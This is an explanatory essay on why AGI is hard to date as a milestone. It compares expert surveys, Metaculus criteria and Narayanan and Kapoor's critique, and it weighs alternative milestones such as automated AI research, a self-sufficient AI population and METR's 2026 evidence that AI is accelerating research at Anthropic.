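Forecasters can treat AGI as an event only if they specify what would count as AGI, and even then the dates they predict depend heavily on the wording. The most useful alternatives are milestones in automating AI research, which might matter more than AGI because they would speed up AI progress. These milestones are somewhat easier to measure, but AI will probably reach them gradually too. A forecast of AGI can still be useful without an agreed definition if AI is likely to meet all the competing definitions at around the same time.

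### Two questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A separate question asked the same about every *occupation*, and the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

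The answers to the two questions should have been nearly the same. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating on them and deciding when not to operate. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do the surgeon's job. Every occupation should be automatable by the time every task is, if not before. Both questions also included an instruction to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

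Earlier surveys in the series had the same gap. The table includes a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought that occupations include physical work and tasks don't, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Before the question about occupations, researchers also had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job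 that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate probably leads people to give a later date for automating all of them.

The way people had to express their uncertainty also affected their forecasts. Half of them received a probability, such as 50%, and supplied the year. The other half received a number of years, such as 20, and supplied the probability. For the question about tasks, the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, although both had the same definition. The figure of 2047 is a compromise between the two groups, and nobody knows which was more accurate.

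Both questions already had fairly careful definitions, so better ones would not have prevented this. People seem to have pictured different things when they read about "tasks" and "occupations", or to have answered without working through the definition. A survey's median date for AGI is therefore a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, though changes between surveys that use the same wording are still informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier.

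The researchers also misjudged some much more specific milestones, so a precise question makes a forecast easier to check but not necessarily accurate. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced its proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, about three years after the survey.

### Tests that stand in for AGI

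Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, deals with vagueness by writing a list of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first AGI be first developed and demonstrated?* acknowledges that AGI is hard to define precisely. It asks for a single unified system that can do several things which a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a fairly weak version of the Turing test, of the kind used for a competition called the Loebner Prize
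- score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test, which consists of sentences like the one about the piano and the door, where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari video game.

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick judged in February 2026 that AI had met all of these criteria except the video game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT.

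Those are three different models, and the question requires one system that can do everything. This is a smaller problem than it might be, because newer models can probably do whatever GPT-3 and GPT-4 could. But adding together the achievements of separate systems is a mistake the AGI Society warned against.

The Atari game shows a bigger problem with such lists. The four abilities did not arrive together, which makes it harder to treat them as signs of one general ability. Models passed the Winograd test years before the others, and the remaining item is a game that few people would now choose as evidence of general intelligence. If a model explored the last room tomorrow, the question would have a clear answer, but we would learn very little about what AI can do. We would learn just as little if the room stayed unexplored because no developer had tried.

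The forecasts have also shifted by many years. The Decoder reported at one point that forecasters expected AI to meet the easier set of criteria in January 2026, while a year earlier they had expected October 2042. By September 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was November 2027. For Metaculus' stricter question about general AI, a copy on Longterm Wiki gives an estimate of September 2032 as of March 2026.

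A list of tests is still better than no list, because two people who disagree about the Metaculus question know exactly what would prove one of them wrong. Neither Brockman nor Huang specified what would prove them wrong when they announced AGI. But the tests are only proxies, and developers can pass them without producing whatever they were supposed to indicate.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that better criteria can't solve the problem, because no level of ability will have sudden effects. They compare AGI to the first atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and it affected the world almost immediately. They think neither will be true of AGI.

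Their main argument is that adoption is slow. Before a new technology can change the economy, companies have to design products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. This took decades for electricity and computers. Even in the Industrial Revolution, average growth was below 3% a year, and the period was remarkable for how long that growth lasted. As machines make some tasks cheap, workers also adapt by moving to tasks that machines can't yet do.

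Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what people allow it to do. A system might be able to run a medical trial better than any scientist, but it can't replace medical researchers if nobody lets it experiment on patients. Whether a system meets OpenAI's economic definition of AGI therefore depends partly on the conditions it operates in, so nobody could check this by testing a model in a laboratory.

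They argue that we can therefore identify AGI only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a developer has to define it by properties of the system, and the same system could have large or small effects depending on how people use it.

This is a convincing argument against expecting the economy to change on the day a company announces AGI, but a less convincing argument that the technology will be ordinary. oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. A transformation that took 30 years could still be unlike any before it. A milestone can also be worth dating even if its effects are gradual. The invention of the transistor was a milestone, although most people didn't own anything containing one for years afterwards.

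### The exception for AI research

The most serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor is the possibility that AI will automate AI research. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't need to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Better models would speed up research, which would produce still better models, in a process called recursive self-improvement.

Whether this process accelerates depends on two numbers. Suppose each generation of AI multiplies the speed of research by f, but the next generation needs h times as much research as the last. If the first generation takes T₀ to develop, the one that comes n generations later takes

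Tₙ = T₀ × (h / f)ⁿ

Suppose each generation does research twice as fast as the last (f = 2) and the amount of research needed stays the same (h = 1). If the first generation takes 12 months, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of generations fits into two years until some other limit slows progress. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the last (h = 2), every generation takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. The important threshold is where f exceeds h. No test of a single model can reveal when that happens, because h depends on how hard the remaining problems are.

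Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect a large h or a small f: research might need data that companies can collect only from real use, it needs expensive computing power, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement could have some sudden effects. They recommend an early-warning system for it. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this process, since AI could meet a definition while still far from recursive self-improvement, or the reverse.

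That last point seems right, so the reply about AI research doesn't show that AGI is a useful milestone. A system could be excellent at designing experiments and writing code but hopeless at running a school or reading a clock. It might cross the threshold that matters most while failing nearly every definition of AGI. Someone who cares about that threshold would do better to forecast it directly than to forecast AGI.

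In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of METR told Narayanan she fears that companies will use AI almost entirely to do more AI research, so that the rest of the world sees few effects until they arrive all at once. Narayanan expects the effects outside to be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if AI companies let their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large amounts of money. He said that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

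### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In late 2026, two leading companies provided evidence on how far this has gone. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they published their conclusions on 5 November. Google DeepMind assessed itself in October, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

METR's main evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

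Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole, according to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still need human correction. The share of changes that engineers fully delegate to AI rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. After April 2026, an internal index based on 92 tests rose by 0.118 points per month, compared with 0.091 before.

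| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | METR | The company itself |
| Recent progress compared with earlier | 1.9 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| Uncertainty | 1.5 to 2.8 times | Not clearly different from no change |
| Main explanation offered | Help from AI | More investment and computing power |

These results conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind's index rose about 30% faster, but the data were too noisy to rule out chance, so the result doesn't show that there was no acceleration. METR's estimate is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so they may overstate progress on less clearly defined work.

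Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to say how much. METR also depends on companies for access, which worries some of its critics, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The acceleration is hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at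 public models could argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

One of METR's figures suggests that bottlenecks still matter. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress only doubled. People may simply overestimate how much AI helps them. But a gap of this size would also appear if AI sped up only part of the work. If half of the work went 12 times as fast and the other half stayed the same, the whole would go

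1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could then only double the speed of research, until it learned to do the other half. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind this conclusion is among the material that Anthropic redacted.

Google's leaders have described the situation more dramatically than the company's October assessment did. That month, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement. On 29 November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may reflect real change since October or a looser use of the term. Like "AGI", "recursive self-improvement"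 is starting to mean different things to different people. The News International describes it as AI helping scientists to build its successors, which has been happening for years, while The Indian Express defines it as AI designing its own successor with no human help, which nobody claims to have achieved.

The evidence suggests that AI is already accelerating AI research at at least one company, which is more than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay would lead us to expect. It doesn't show that anyone has crossed a threshold. METR found that human researchers remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant, so as far as is publicly known, the condition that would have changed Narayanan's mind has not been met. An acceleration that builds up over a year is also gradual enough for observers to track, unlike the explosion of a bomb.

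### More specific milestones

Since AGI now looks like a fuzzy cloud, Toner wants forecasters to replace it with something more specific. Toner observes that people use "AGI" in two ways. Some want to say that AI still has a long way to go, and they could just say so, or talk about superintelligence. Others want to predict that the world will change once AI reaches some point, and Toner advises them to name the point and explain why it would cause the change. The suggestions include:

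- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an explosive increase in capability
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could permanently put huge numbers of people out of work
- AI that can maintain itself without humans, and could therefore do without us
- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration, which should change how we treat it.

Linking each milestone to a consequence is an improvement because it shows which details of the definition matter. If we are worried about jobs, for instance, it makes no difference whether the AI is conscious. But some of these milestones are no easier to recognise than AGI. To measure how adaptable a system is, someone has to choose the tasks it must adapt to, as with Chollet's definition. And there is no agreed test for consciousness, so AI could become conscious without anyone knowing.

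### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra proposed a more vivid milestone in January 2026. AI is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, the AI systems, with their robots, factories and power stations, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to repair the electricity grid, mine quartz, turn it into chips and construct buildings to house the chips. Eventually they would need to discover new science to replace materials that ran out.

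This definition avoids the problem that defeats most others, because nobody has to decide whether reading clocks counts for 1% or 10% of general intelligence. The physical world determines which abilities the AI population needs. If the population can't fix a broken electrical transformer and has no substitute, it will fail however good it is at mathematics. Being bad at poetry might not affect the result.

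The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do in principle. A very capable AI might die out because humans had kept the job of maintaining power stations and there were too few robots to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor would count this as a defect, since it mixes capability with adoption, but Cotra considers it an advantage. The AI industry is eager to automate itself, and Cotra doubts that regulation or physical obstacles would delay this by more than a couple of years once the systems were good enough. Anyone who expects a delay of decades disagrees with Cotra about something important, and forecasting the milestone makes that disagreement explicit.

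Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Many people who say we already have AGI would find these dates far too early, which suggests they mean something much weaker by "AGI".

However, nobody can run the test, and Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and it isn't clear whether the few humans still working could be replaced. The milestone would also come too late for many purposes. For example, office workers could lose their jobs long before robots could build a chip factory.

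### Defining AI by its effects

Some forecasters prefer to ask about "transformative AI", which they usually define as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. With this definition, they don't have to choose which tasks the AI must be able to do. The change could come from one general system, thousands of specialised ones or a system with serious weaknesses, so the definition suits people who think AGI is an idealised concept.

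Defining transformative AI by its effects makes its arrival harder to date. Someone living in Britain in 1780 could not have known that an industrial revolution was under way, because annual growth was still modest and its importance depended on what happened over the next century. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to definitions based on effects applies fully here. The definition also leaves open which date counts. If a company releases a system in 2028 and it transforms the economy by 2045, one forecaster could say transformative AI arrived in 2028 and another could say 2045.

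More specific effects are easier to date. Toner suggests watching for a civilisation's energy output to grow tenfold every year, because some experts think that AI could transform the world without extraordinary economic statistics. Such growth would be hard to miss, but by then it would be too late to prepare for it, so a forecaster would need earlier signs.

### Would the company rather lose its people or its AI?

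The most detailed milestones proposed as replacements for AGI come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that became known in 2025 for its scenario *AI 2027*. The group defines these milestones mostly by imagining a choice that an AI company might have to make.

| Milestone | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
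| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

Defining milestones by a hypothetical choice, such as whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI, is a clever way to avoid listing tasks, since the company has to weigh them all when it decides. But these milestones are weaker than their names suggest. Suppose engineers and AI together produce 100 units of work, AI alone would produce 40 and engineers alone would produce 30. The company would rather lose its engineers, so it counts as having an automated coder, even though sacking them would cut its output by 60%. It could also reach this milestone partly because its engineers had forgotten how to work without AI.

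No company will actually make this choice, so forecasters need a measurable proxy for it. The group first used METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they could not tell what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers' work and project that forwards.

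The last milestone in the table is a demanding definition of AGI and has the same difficulties. Cotra complains that people read phrases like "virtually all" in very different ways.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of METR's estimate. All the contributors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

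They tried several simple projections, which start from different measurements.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up research for each point of general capability | July to December 2027 |
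| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on METR's findings and Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before, several of the projected dates would move later together. METR's estimate also greatly surprised the group. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Either the model or the measurement may be wrong.

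Its forecasts have changed direction before.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI most likely to automate coding in 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coding around 2030, superintelligence in 2034 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo moves the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

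The first two rows come from The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* and the third from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In less than a year, the group gave up on 2027 and then returned to it. The dates swing because small changes in an estimated growth rate have large effects on when an accelerating trend reaches a given level. Vague definitions aren't the cause, since the definitions have stayed much the same. Forecasters can reasonably change their minds when the evidence changes, but the history suggests giving each new date a wide margin of error.

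Even people who share the group's concerns differ about the date. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He says recursive self-improvement will not begin at a single moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy that doesn't depend on imaginary choices. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already reached the threshold, while Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently" do so. The estimated speedup is 1.9 times, with a range from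 1.5 to 2.8, so either could be right. More data could settle the disagreement because it is about a measurement.

### When a vague target is good enough

A forecast of AGI has two sources of uncertainty. We don't know when AI will reach any particular level, and we don't know which level the forecaster means. If the two are independent and we measure each by its standard deviation in years, the total is

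σ_total = √(σ_date² + σ_definition²)

Suppose that in 2005 someone's forecast of when AGI would arrive was uncertain by 30 years, and that the dates for different definitions of AGI varied by 3 years. The total uncertainty was √(900 + 9), or about 30.1 years, so arguing about definitions would have been a waste of time. Now suppose that the uncertainty about the date has fallen to 3 years, and the dates for different definitions still vary by 3 years. The total is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 years, so the same 3-year variation now makes the total uncertainty 41% larger.

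The Metaculus forecasts are close to the second case. In September 2025, forecasters gave a 50% chance that AI would meet the easier criteria between December 2025 and June 2032, a range of six and a half years. The estimate for the stricter question is nearly five years later than the median for the easier one. "AGI by 2030" could therefore be likely under one set of criteria and unlikely under the other.

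How much time passes between AI meeting one definition of AGI and meeting the others depends on whether research accelerates. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could go from automating AI research to outperforming experts at nearly everything within about a year. It would then meet most definitions so quickly that a government preparing for one would have to prepare for all of them, and a single rough date would be good enough. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model could pass every exam decades before the economy stops needing office workers, and a single date would mislead almost everyone who used it. A forecaster who doesn't know which view is right needs to give separate dates for the milestones that matter to the decision at hand.
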